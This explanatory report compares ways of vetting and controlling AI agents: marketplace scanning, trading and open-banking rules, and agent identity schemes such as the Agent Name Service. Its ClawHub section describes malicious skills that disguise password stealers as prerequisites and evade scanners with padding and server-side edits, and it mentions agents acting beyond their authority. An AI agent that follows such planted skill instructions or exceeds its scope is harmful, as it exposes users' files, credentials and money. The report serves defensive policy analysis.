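OpenAI does more checking for its ChatGPT app directory, which it opened to outside developers in December 2025. It reviews each app before listing it. The apps are built on MCP and their developers generally run the servers, so a developer can still change what an app does without changing its approved description. Koc and colleagues cite an evaluation that traced related privacy and safety problems in ChatGPT plugins, the directory's predecessor, to outside authorship and reliance on descriptions in ordinary language.

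### How malicious skills filled ClawHub

The best-documented failure occurred at ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw users download skills from ClawHub, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell the agent how to do a task. A skill can use whatever the agent can, which may include the user's email, files and passwords.

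*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that, at the start of 2026, publishing a skill in the marketplace required only a SKILL.md instruction file and an account more than a week old. The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills in the marketplace. Its report, *ClawHavoc* (2026), identified 341 of them (12%) as malicious, 335 of which apparently came from one campaign.

The main trick was to present malware as a prerequisite. A skill for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, would come with professional-looking documentation, including instructions to first download a program or paste a command into the computer's terminal. Doing so installed software that stole passwords and wallets. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. Two other skills did search a betting market, but a line hidden deep in their working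 code gave an attacker control of the machine.

By 16 February the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, just under 8%. Other counts differ widely:

- The security firm Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.
- *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 in a historical copy of ClawHub, but its researchers checked each one by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.
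- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from several public registries that found 157 malicious ones, or 0.16%, by observing their behaviour.

The share of bad skills depends heavily on the date, the registry and the standard of proof. Copies also affect it, since *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that the 703 malicious skills it examined from ClawHub came mostly from a few large campaigns. This suggests that verifying publishers' identities would have made the attack harder, because twelve anonymous accounts did much of the damage.

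### What scanning changed

In February 2026 OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal compares the package with known files, and an AI model analyses what the skill's instructions and code would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw warned from the start that the scans would miss some attacks, especially those written as ordinary instructions to the agent.

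Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that were still available. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick that Koi had described in February. Another had 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Five is few for a marketplace of that size, but Unit 42 doesn't give a rate, and it sells protection against such attacks.

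One of the five had the same weakness as the bait-and-switch apps. It offered advice on banks and brokerages. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time by editing the list, and daily rescans would not detect the edit because the package itself stayed the same.

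Adding scanners helps less than one might expect. Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation or the chip company NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware, a second scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. At least one scanner flagged 53% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%.

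Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners' different purposes. Of the 206 skills with a final automated verdict of "malicious" on ClawHub, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills with a "suspicious" verdict. Many of these may be harmless. One, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, was a genuine television remote control, but it could also take commands through channels its documentation barely mentioned. The final verdicts also came from an AI model, so the comparison can't show which scanner was right.

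None of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill. Koc and colleagues consider running skills in an isolated environment the most accurate test, but an expensive one for a whole registry. Human review would also be slow. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes for each suspicious skill, the backlog at the end of May would have taken about 8,500 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work.

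## How do regulators control which software may trade or reach bank accounts?

Financial regulators rely less on inspecting software than app stores do. Trading programs have sent orders to stock exchanges for decades without a person approving each one, and banks in Europe must let outside firms' software access their customers' accounts. In both cases, the law holds an identified firm responsible for the software. The trading rules also require automatic limits on what a program can do while it runs. These limits are especially relevant to agents, because no test can show everything an agent will do.

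### The broker that lends its access

An investment fund that isn't a member of a stock exchange has to trade through a broker that is. Some funds want to send orders straight from their own computers, using the broker's identifier. US brokers used to be able to allow this without checking the orders before they reached the exchange, a practice known as "naked" access. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. *Market Access*, published by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, explains that the rule has effectively prohibited naked access.

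The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires the broker to check each order before it enters the market. The broker's system must reject an order that would take the client, or the broker as a whole, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the system, and the broker's surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of every trade.

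Suppose a broker gives a fund a limit of $10 million, and the fund's positions and open orders already come to $9.7 million. The fund's software then sends an order for 10,000 shares at $50 each. This would bring the total to $10.2 million, so the broker's system rejects the order. The system can make this check without any information about why the software placed the order or whether buying the shares is a good idea.

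These limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client can't raise its own limits. The broker can assign some regulatory checks to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but the assigning broker remains responsible for them. Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive, not an outside certifier, must certify that they comply with the rule.

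A broker has a stronger reason to be careful than a certificate authority, because it may have to pay for trades that its client can't afford and can also be fined. A certificate authority loses little when a website with a valid certificate defrauds someone. Many brokers still do the job badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that set limits too high for their business, left some types of order out of the checks, or relied on a vendor's tools without understanding how they worked. Some had no proper procedure for raising a client's limit during the day and lowering it afterwards.

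The Market Access Rule is still in force. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing several other trading rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the proposed changes to the Market Access Rule are conforming amendments, needed because it refers to one of the rules the SEC would repeal.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one of Knight's systems went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

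The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day. To take part, Knight had written new code for a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had not deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and did not retest the function afterwards.

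Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

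Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. But they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from, and their monitoring tool couldn't stop new ones. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

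In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others short, and it lost over $460 million on these positions. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

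### Which control would have stopped it

The SEC thought that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the event. Acting on the emails could also have prevented it, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Each of these measures depends on someone checking the right thing. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have worked even if no one understood the fault.

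Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it after about 80 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate it would have lost around $14 million on a $200 million position.

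Testing the new code more thoroughly would probably not have helped, since it worked wherever Knight had installed it. A certifier could have correctly approved the code without knowing that it was missing from the eighth server. An agent's certifier would face the same problem and would see even less of the operator's machines.

Knight's own certification was no better. In 2011 its compliance department concluded that the firm met the Market Access Rule, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that nobody noticed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices.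 It fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The risk of losing its own money was evidently not enough to make Knight connect its limits to its orders.

### What the EU requires before, during and after trading

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, regulates trading algorithms in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the technical rules, which cover an algorithm from development to yearly review.

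A firm must run a conformance test before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and again when the exchange materially changes its systems. The test checks that the software works as intended with the exchange's order-matching system and processes the exchange's market data properly. A2A's testing kit does a comparable job for agents. Passing either test is little evidence that the software makes sensible decisions.

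The firm must separately test the algorithm's behaviour to make sure that it does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. These tests must run away from the firm's live systems, in its own environment or one supplied by an exchange or vendor. The firm chooses the methods, judges the results and remains fully responsible. Companion rules for exchanges require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms, so the certificate comes from the firm that wants to start trading.

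Because tests can miss things, the firm must also set limits before launch on how many securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and how many exchanges it uses. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A similar record would help an agent's certifier decide when to retest, provided the operator kept it honestly.

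While the algorithm trades, automatic controls block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes and cap the number of messages. Another control, the execution throttle, counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, switches the system off until a designated employee switches it back on. A throttle on Knight's router might well have stopped Power Peg, which repeated the same action millions of times.

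The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the algorithm in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds. The companion EU rules set the same limit for exchanges. At Knight's average pace, the unwanted positions would have reached about $12 million after five seconds. An alert then would have been early enough, but Knight's senior staff noticed the problem around the market's opening and still took most of an hour to stop it.

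The firm therefore also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. To cancel only some of them, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The function can't undo completed trades, which caused Knight's losses.

Once a year the firm assesses its own systems and writes a report, which its senior management must approve. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Regulators don't test the software as part of this process.

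### When a client passes its access on

The EU rules place additional duties on brokers that lend their access to clients. Before admitting a client, the broker must look into the client's ownership, trading strategies, controls, past trading, finances and any available disciplinary history. It must reassess the client's systems every year. The client's orders must always pass through limits that only the broker can change, even if the client has its own limits. The broker must also be able to stop the orders or suspend the client.

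A client may resell its access to its own clients if the broker allows it. The broker must then be able to tell the different streams of orders apart, but it doesn't have to know who is behind each one. The reselling client must vet its own clients at least as strictly as the broker vetted it. Agents that hand tasks to other agents create much the same chain. The supplier could require the manufacturer's agent to label requests that come from a subcontractor's agent, and hold the manufacturer responsible for vetting the subcontractor.

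National supervisors have not applied the EU rules uniformly. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing in February to bring their practices closer on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing. The briefing isn't binding, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* by the law firm CMS. It covers AI to some extent and uses a broad reading of algorithmic trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts if an algorithm sets any one parameter of an order, even when a human intervenes. An AI agent that only chose how many shares to buy, and left the final decision to a trader, would apparently fall under the rules.

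### Registering the designer or the algorithm

FINRA also requires some of the people who build trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. Under Regulatory Notice 16-21, which FINRA still lists among its guidance on market access, this applies to staff primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or for supervising that work day to day. Registration gives FINRA a named person to question or discipline, but the exam doesn't test the algorithms.

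The requirement applies to people who work for a broker. It is hard to apply to a customer who types a trading strategy into an AI agent in plain English, or to the engineers at an AI company who trained the underlying model. Both may affect the agent's trades more than anyone at the broker does.

Of the regimes here, India's comes closest to certifying individual programs. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Indian securities regulator, requires a broker to get an exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers to ordinary investors. The exchange gives the algorithm an identifier, which every order it generates must carry. If the algorithm causes problems, the exchange can block its orders without cutting off the broker's other customers. The exchange must also run simulation tests on all algorithms and monitor how they behave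 in the market.

Companies that sell algorithms need the exchange's approval too, although SEBI doesn't regulate them directly. They are legally the broker's agents, and the broker alone handles investors' complaints about algorithmic trading. Each vendor and client connects with its own key from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send more orders per second than a set threshold. They may use a registered algorithm only for themselves and close family.

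SEBI distinguishes algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce ("white box") from those whose logic they can't ("black box"). The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. Whenever the logic changes, the provider has to register it again as a new algorithm.

SEBI's rule works best for programs that change rarely and on purpose. An agent based on a large language model would seem to be a black box under the rule. If every model update or rewritten instruction counted as a change of logic, the provider might have to register the agent again every few weeks, or even every day. Otherwise, the registration would soon be out of date.

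Brokers struggled with the new system even for ordinary algorithms. SEBI postponed the start from 1 August 2025 to 1 October. Most brokers still needed more time to adapt their systems, so SEBI (2025) let those that were ready begin in October and gave the rest until 1 April 2026.

### AI agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

AI agents are already trading under these rules in the United States. In May 2026 the online broker Robinhood began letting technically skilled customers connect their own agents through MCP. In late September it offered ready-made agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to all its roughly 29 million customers. As safeguards, each agent trades from a separate account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time or require it to ask before each transaction (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

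Over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by then, and Robinhood counted nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 per account, so the figure may well include actions other than trades, such as price requests.

It is unclear who would be liable if one of these agents made a costly mistake. According to Roberts, Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like acting on a friend's. In a letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress pointed to disclaimers in which brokers say they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect. The members asked whether using such an agent reduces any of the broker's legal duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register with the SEC.

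The Market Access Rule requires a broker to apply its limits before an order reaches the exchange, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chose the trade. But those limits exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys $200 of the wrong company's shares, the order passes every check because it is small, correctly formatted and affordable. The customer's own limit would keep the loss small but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

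FINRA has begun to look at this kind of error. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes types of agents, including those that execute trades, and Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that the risks FINRA identified in January include agents acting beyond their intended scope and authority. In June, US senator Warner (2026) urged the Treasury to convene interested parties because of the lack of regulatory clarity about agents in finance.

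### How outside software reaches a bank account

Suppose the manufacturer wants its purchasing agent to pay for the valves straight from a bank account. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a customer can let an outside firm start payments or read account data, and the bank has to cooperate. This is called open banking. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

The outside firm first needs a licence from a national regulator. If it starts payments, it must have at least €50,000 of capital, plus insurance or a similar guarantee against its liabilities. A firm that only reads account data goes through a lighter registration, though it needs insurance too. The regulator examines the firm's management, security and finances but does not approve each version of its software.

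The firm then gets a digital certificate from an issuer that EU governments supervise. The certificate contains the firm's name, key, licence number and regulator's name and, unlike a website certificate, lists the services the firm may provide. The bank's computers can read these details and refuse a payment request from a firm that may only read data.

A firm's certificate can still be valid after the regulator has withdrawn its licence, so banks also need to check a current list of licensed firms. The European Banking Authority combines information from national regulators in a central register. In the UK, Open Banking Limited, a body set up on the competition authority's orders, runs a directory of participating banks and licensed firms.

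The certificates depend closely on the licences, as the UK's departure from the EU showed. At the end of 2020, British firms lost their right to EU certificates of this kind, although their conduct and software had not changed. The UK regulator had to let them use other certificates to identify themselves to British banks.

Conformance tests in open banking mostly check the bank's interface. A bank has little reason to build a good connection for firms that may compete with it, and early interfaces were often poor. EU rules require banks to provide a test environment, without real customer data, where outside firms can try the connection. Open Banking Limited offers tools to check whether a bank's interface follows the UK standard. None of these tests shows whether the outside firm's software will pay the right supplier.

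A bank has much less choice than a broker about whom to admit. It can't require a licensed firm to sign a contract, and it can refuse access only with evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent activity, which it must report to the regulator. This protects new firms from being shut out by their competitors, but it also means banks rely heavily on the regulator having checked each firm properly.

### Who approves the payment, and who pays for mistakes

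The customer normally has to approve an online payment with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The approval is valid only for a particular amount and payee. If the manufacturer approves £4,800 for the valve supplier, nobody can reuse that approval to send £5,800 or pay someone else. The approval is good evidence of what the customer wanted, but requiring a person to approve every purchase limits an agent's autonomy.

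Variable recurring payments, a UK scheme, are a better fit. The customer approves a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the outside firm can then make payments within those limits without asking again. Since 2022 the largest UK banks have had to support this for transfers between a customer's own accounts. If the scheme were extended to business purchases, the manufacturer's bank could enforce the agent's £5,000 limit.

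When a customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank usually has to refund it by the end of the next business day. If the outside firm was at fault, it has to compensate the bank. The customer doesn't have to work out which company failed before getting the money back. This arrangement would be useful for agents, whose mistakes could come from the operator, the model's developer or another agent in the chain.

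However, it can be unclear whether an agent's payment is "unauthorised". If the manufacturer gave its agent permission to buy valves and the agent bought the wrong ones, the bank could argue that the payment was authorised. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster, who worried whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong after two agents have settled identity and authorisation between themselves.

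The EU is replacing PSD2. In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. PSD2 remains in force until the new rules are formally adopted and a transition period ends. The Commission's proposal kept the licensing of outside firms and added a dashboard where customers could see which firms have access to their accounts and withdraw that access.

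### Where agents differ from trading programs

An order for shares has a few fixed fields, such as the security, the quantity and the price. A computer can multiply the quantity by the price and compare the result with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second. Agents that use A2A, however, can exchange ordinary sentences. The supplier's agent might offer to hold its price if the manufacturer promises to buy the same quantity next year, and the purchasing agent might agree. A spending limit wouldn't block that agreement, because no money moves at that point. It also couldn't stop the agent from revealing the highest price the manufacturer would pay.

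Operators could narrow this gap by letting agents negotiate in free text but accepting a purchase only on a structured form. The form would state the part number, quantity, price and delivery date, and a separate program would check it before the purchase became binding. This would restore much of what makes the trading rules work. A check for duplicates, for example, would catch an agent that ordered the same 400 valves twice. But the wrong part at a normal price would still get through, and the form would not protect information the agent had already given away.

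A share order also has to pass through a broker, while the two companies' agents can talk directly, and there may be nobody between them to set limits or take responsibility. The bank sees the payment but not the messages that led to it, and card networks, some of which now run programmes for agents, are in a similar position. A cloud platform may carry the messages without knowing how much the manufacturer meant to spend. If any of these firms were liable for everything an agent did, it would have a good reason to turn away small or unfamiliar operators.

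Limits on each agent also don't prevent harm from many agents acting at once. Foster and Sherman warn in their letter that agents trained on similar data could make the same trades at the same time. If 100,000 customers' agents each sold $5,000 of one company's shares on the same morning, they would sell $500 million without any agent breaking a $5,000 limit. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A2A has no central exchange that could pause orders if thousands of purchasing agents suddenly ordered from one supplier.

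Finally, an EU broker knows its clients, because it must examine each one before admitting it and be able to trace the client's orders to a particular trading desk or trader. But the valve supplier may have only the purchasing agent's credential. The supplier would need to know whose agent it was before it could set sensible limits for the agent or hold anyone responsible for it.

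## What do current identity schemes prove about an agent?

Researchers began proposing identity schemes for agents in 2024, and companies have since built several. Most of these schemes can link an agent to a web domain or an account, and some can also show what its operator allowed it to do. None tests how the agent behaves, though some can include results from tests done by others.

### The early proposals

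*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. It compared this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. Two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them, and an ID for the whole system would not distinguish them.

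The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as test results, past incidents or the name of the company running the system. The supplier could rely on it only if it had arrived unaltered, came from its claimed author and belonged to this instance, and if the supplier trusted that author. Encryption and digital signatures can establish the first two conditions. The third needs more care, because a dishonest operator could copy an honest agent's ID. Cryptography can't settle whether to trust the author. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems could have a large impact, such as in financial transactions. They thought services should still accept systems without IDs.

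*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between identity binding, certification and IDs. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for it. Certification provides assurance about the agent's properties or behaviour, and the ID holds the information from both. An intermediary could keep the legal identity private and release it only when needed, such as for a lawsuit. The paper also points out that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even if only one company adopts it. This may be one reason companies are slow to adopt IDs.

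*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on what an agent may do. Under its scheme, the manufacturer's purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for users to other websites. The provider signs a token, a small digital file that describes the manager. The manager then registers the purchasing agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent. The manager signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. If the supplier trusts the identity provider, it can check that the three tokens belong together and that the manager approved purchases of up to £5,000.

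People usually give agents instructions in ordinary language, but an instruction like "don't spend too much on valves" is hard to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate such instructions into precise rules, which the manager reviews and ordinary software then enforces. They prefer rules about which accounts, files and tools the agent can use, because those rules still hold if someone tricks the agent. Asking the manager about every doubtful case would be safer in theory, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

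### How the Agent Name Service registers an agent

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one of the more developed proposals for agents that deal with strangers. Courtney and colleagues tie every agent to a web domain in their draft of its second version. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domains and would presumably benefit if every agent needed one.

Suppose the valve supplier wants to register version 1.4.0 of its quoting agent. The supplier sends a registration authority the agent's domain, version number and at least one address for requests, and asks for a certificate. The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, using the same automated method as Let's Encrypt. It then obtains two certificates for the agent and records the registration in a transparency log. The supplier receives the certificates and some records to publish in the domain name system (DNS).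 The agent's full name is now something like ans://v1.4.0.quotes.supplier.example.

One of the two certificates is an ordinary website certificate for the domain, and it doesn't depend on the software version. The other, the identity certificate, contains the agent's full name, including the version. A private certificate authority has to issue it, because the CA/Browser Forum's rules don't allow names of this form in public server certificates. An agent presents its identity certificate when it calls another agent, so if the manufacturer registered its purchasing agent too, the supplier would know which domain was calling.

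The supplier can check that certificate only if its software already trusts the private certificate authority that issued it. The draft allows any organisation to run a registration authority, but leaves the admission rules to a future standards body comparable to the CA/Browser Forum. Until such a body exists, each relying party must decide for itself which registration authorities to trust.

The transparency log works much like the logs for website certificates. It combines its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value remains, which the log's operator signs. To prove that it contains an entry, the log provides one intermediate value for each level of pairing. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Each value is 32 bytes, so the proof is just under a kilobyte. The supplier can attach this proof to a file on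 its own website, where clients can check it without contacting the log.

If the same company runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. The draft's main remedy is to publish the log's summary value regularly on a separate public ledger. This would expose any later change to old entries, but it wouldn't stop the intruder from adding a false new one.

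Every change to the agent's software or settings, even a one-line fix or a return to older code, requires a new version number and a new registration. The project's software kit reduces this process to one command. SEBI, the Indian securities regulator, has a similar rule for black-box trading algorithms, but there an exchange has to approve the algorithm, while an ANS registration authority only records the version. The draft's target for a registration authority is 1,000 registrations an hour. At that rate, one authority could serve 168,000 agents if each changed once a week.

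ANS also addresses the problem of a former domain owner who still holds a valid certificate. The registration authority repeats the domain check at every renewal and new version. If it finds that someone else now controls the domain, it must revoke the old registration.

### What each tier catches in a $50,000 payment

Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has registered a similar-looking domain and obtained a valid website certificate for it. The payment agent needs to work out whether the invoicing agent really belongs to the supplier.

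ANS offers the payment agent three tiers of checks. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check that browsers make. Silver adds DANE, which publishes a certificate's fingerprint in DNS so that the payment agent can compare it with the certificate it received. Gold adds a check that the log contains a matching registration. A tier describes what the client checked, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent.

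The draft doesn't apply the tiers to the $50,000 payment, but the results follow from its rules:

| What goes wrong | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor uses a look-alike domain without registering it with ANS | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Impostor registers the look-alike domain with ANS | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Intruder uses a false certificate for the supplier's real domain | Missed | Caught if the domain uses DNSSEC | Caught if the client can reach the log |
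| Supplier changes its model without registering a new version | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Supplier's agent sends an invoice for the wrong amount | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Silver doesn't help against a look-alike domain because the impostor controls that domain's DNS and can publish a matching fingerprint. Gold catches only an impostor who hasn't registered, and registering requires little more than control of a domain. The log would at least show that the registration was new, and the real supplier might find the look-alike by searching the log. The payment agent could also require a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies, but ANS makes that field optional.

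The simplest defence against the look-alike is not part of ANS. The payment agent's operator can take the supplier's domain from a signed contract and instruct the agent to pay only that domain. The attacker then has to impersonate the real domain, and the higher tiers help against that.

An intruder at a certificate authority, like the one at DigiNotar, could issue a false certificate for the supplier's real domain, but its fingerprint would not match the one in DNS or the log. The DNS check works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, which signs DNS records. If a supplier doesn't use DNSSEC, the registration authority warns it but registers the agent anyway, and clients then fall back to the ordinary certificate check. A client that can't reach the log falls back to Silver and records this. An attacker who can intercept the supplier's traffic may be able to block the log too, much as attackers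 can block browsers' revocation queries. For a payment of $50,000, it would be safer to stop than to fall back, though some payments would be late.

An attacker who takes over the account that controls the supplier's domain can do even more harm, because they can publish a new fingerprint, get a new certificate and pass the domain check. If the attacker registered the agent under a different provider's name, the draft's rules would apparently require the registration authority to revoke the real supplier's registration, as if the supplier had sold the domain. The log would preserve evidence of this, but the $50,000 might be gone before anyone checked it.

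### What a version number leaves out

In the draft's other example, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. If the supplier registers the update, clients can see that the agent is now version 1.4.1, not the audited 1.4.0. But ANS records the version the operator declared, not the code that is running, so the version number stays the same if the supplier hides the update or doesn't know about it.

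The draft provides for monitors that compare an agent's DNS records and published files with the log, but they don't examine the running software either. Courtney and colleagues leave that to future work and list a trusted execution environment as one option. This is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software it has loaded. The statement would show that the audited code was running, but not that the code would send a correct invoice.

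ANS leaves audits and reputation to others. An agent's optional trust card can list security audits by outside firms, and independent scoring services can rate the agent on its record of settled and disputed transactions. The draft includes a sample card for version 1.5.0 of a customer-support agent. That version was registered on 5 March 2026, according to the sample log entry, but the audit on the card is dated 15 January. A client could easily assume that the audit covers version 1.5.0, though nothing on the card shows whether the auditor examined it. The card also includes a list of software components, which the operator issued itself.

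On 23 June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, with supporting statements from companies including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and Cisco. According to the announcement, people would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code has changed. The April draft does neither. It leaves a person's authorisation to a separate token and does not check running code.

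The Agent Name Service (ANS) has since become a Linux Foundation project. Its home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, makes the more modest claim that ANS establishes identity, while applications still decide what another agent may do. It describes the specifications as drafts under active development.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself to a website by signing its requests. The website checks the signatures against public keys that the agent's operator publishes on its own domain. The scheme builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. A valid signature shows which domain's operator vouches for the request, and the website doesn't need an account for the agent or a special certificate authority.

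The signature covers at least the name of the website the agent is contacting, the time of signing and an expiry time. A dishonest website therefore can't reuse the request to impersonate the agent elsewhere. But the signature doesn't have to cover the content of the request. If the manufacturer later denied ordering 400 valves, a signature over the supplier's domain and the time would show only that its agent had made contact. The two companies could agree to sign the order too, and for purchases they probably should.

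The signer is often the company that provides the agent rather than the customer who uses it. OpenAI, for example, began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. An online shop can use the signature to check that a request came from OpenAI's service and not from an impostor, but it can't tell which customer sent the agent. If something went wrong, the shop would have to rely on OpenAI to trace the customer.

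### Workload identity and access tokens

Large companies already have to identify thousands of programs that call one another inside their own networks. SPIFFE is an open specification for giving each of these programs, or "workloads", an identity. The company runs a server that acts as a private certificate authority. Before the server issues a certificate, software on the program's machine checks facts about the program, such as which user account it runs under or which packaged copy of the code it started from. The certificates often last about an hour, and the software renews them automatically.

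SPIFFE can provide better evidence than ANS about which code is running, because the company's systems inspect the program instead of accepting a declared version number. In the valve purchase, however, the supplier would have to trust the manufacturer to run the check honestly on its own server. And if the packaged code contains only a link to a model that runs at an AI company, the model could change without affecting the check. The WIMSE working group at the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, aims to extend workload identity across different systems.

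Neither SPIFFE nor WIMSE determines what a program may do for a particular person. Many services handle that with OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens shown when an app requests permission to read someone's calendar. After the person agrees, an authorisation server issues an access token limited to certain actions. The app presents this token instead of the person's password.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that people control the software. Without changes, it tends to leave operators with two poor options. The agent can reuse a person's token, but then the service can't tell the agent from the person, or it can use an API key, a fixed secret that often allows far more than the task needs. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US government's standards institute, adds that API keys and ordinary access tokens don't prove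 identity, because anyone who finds one in a log or settings file can use it.

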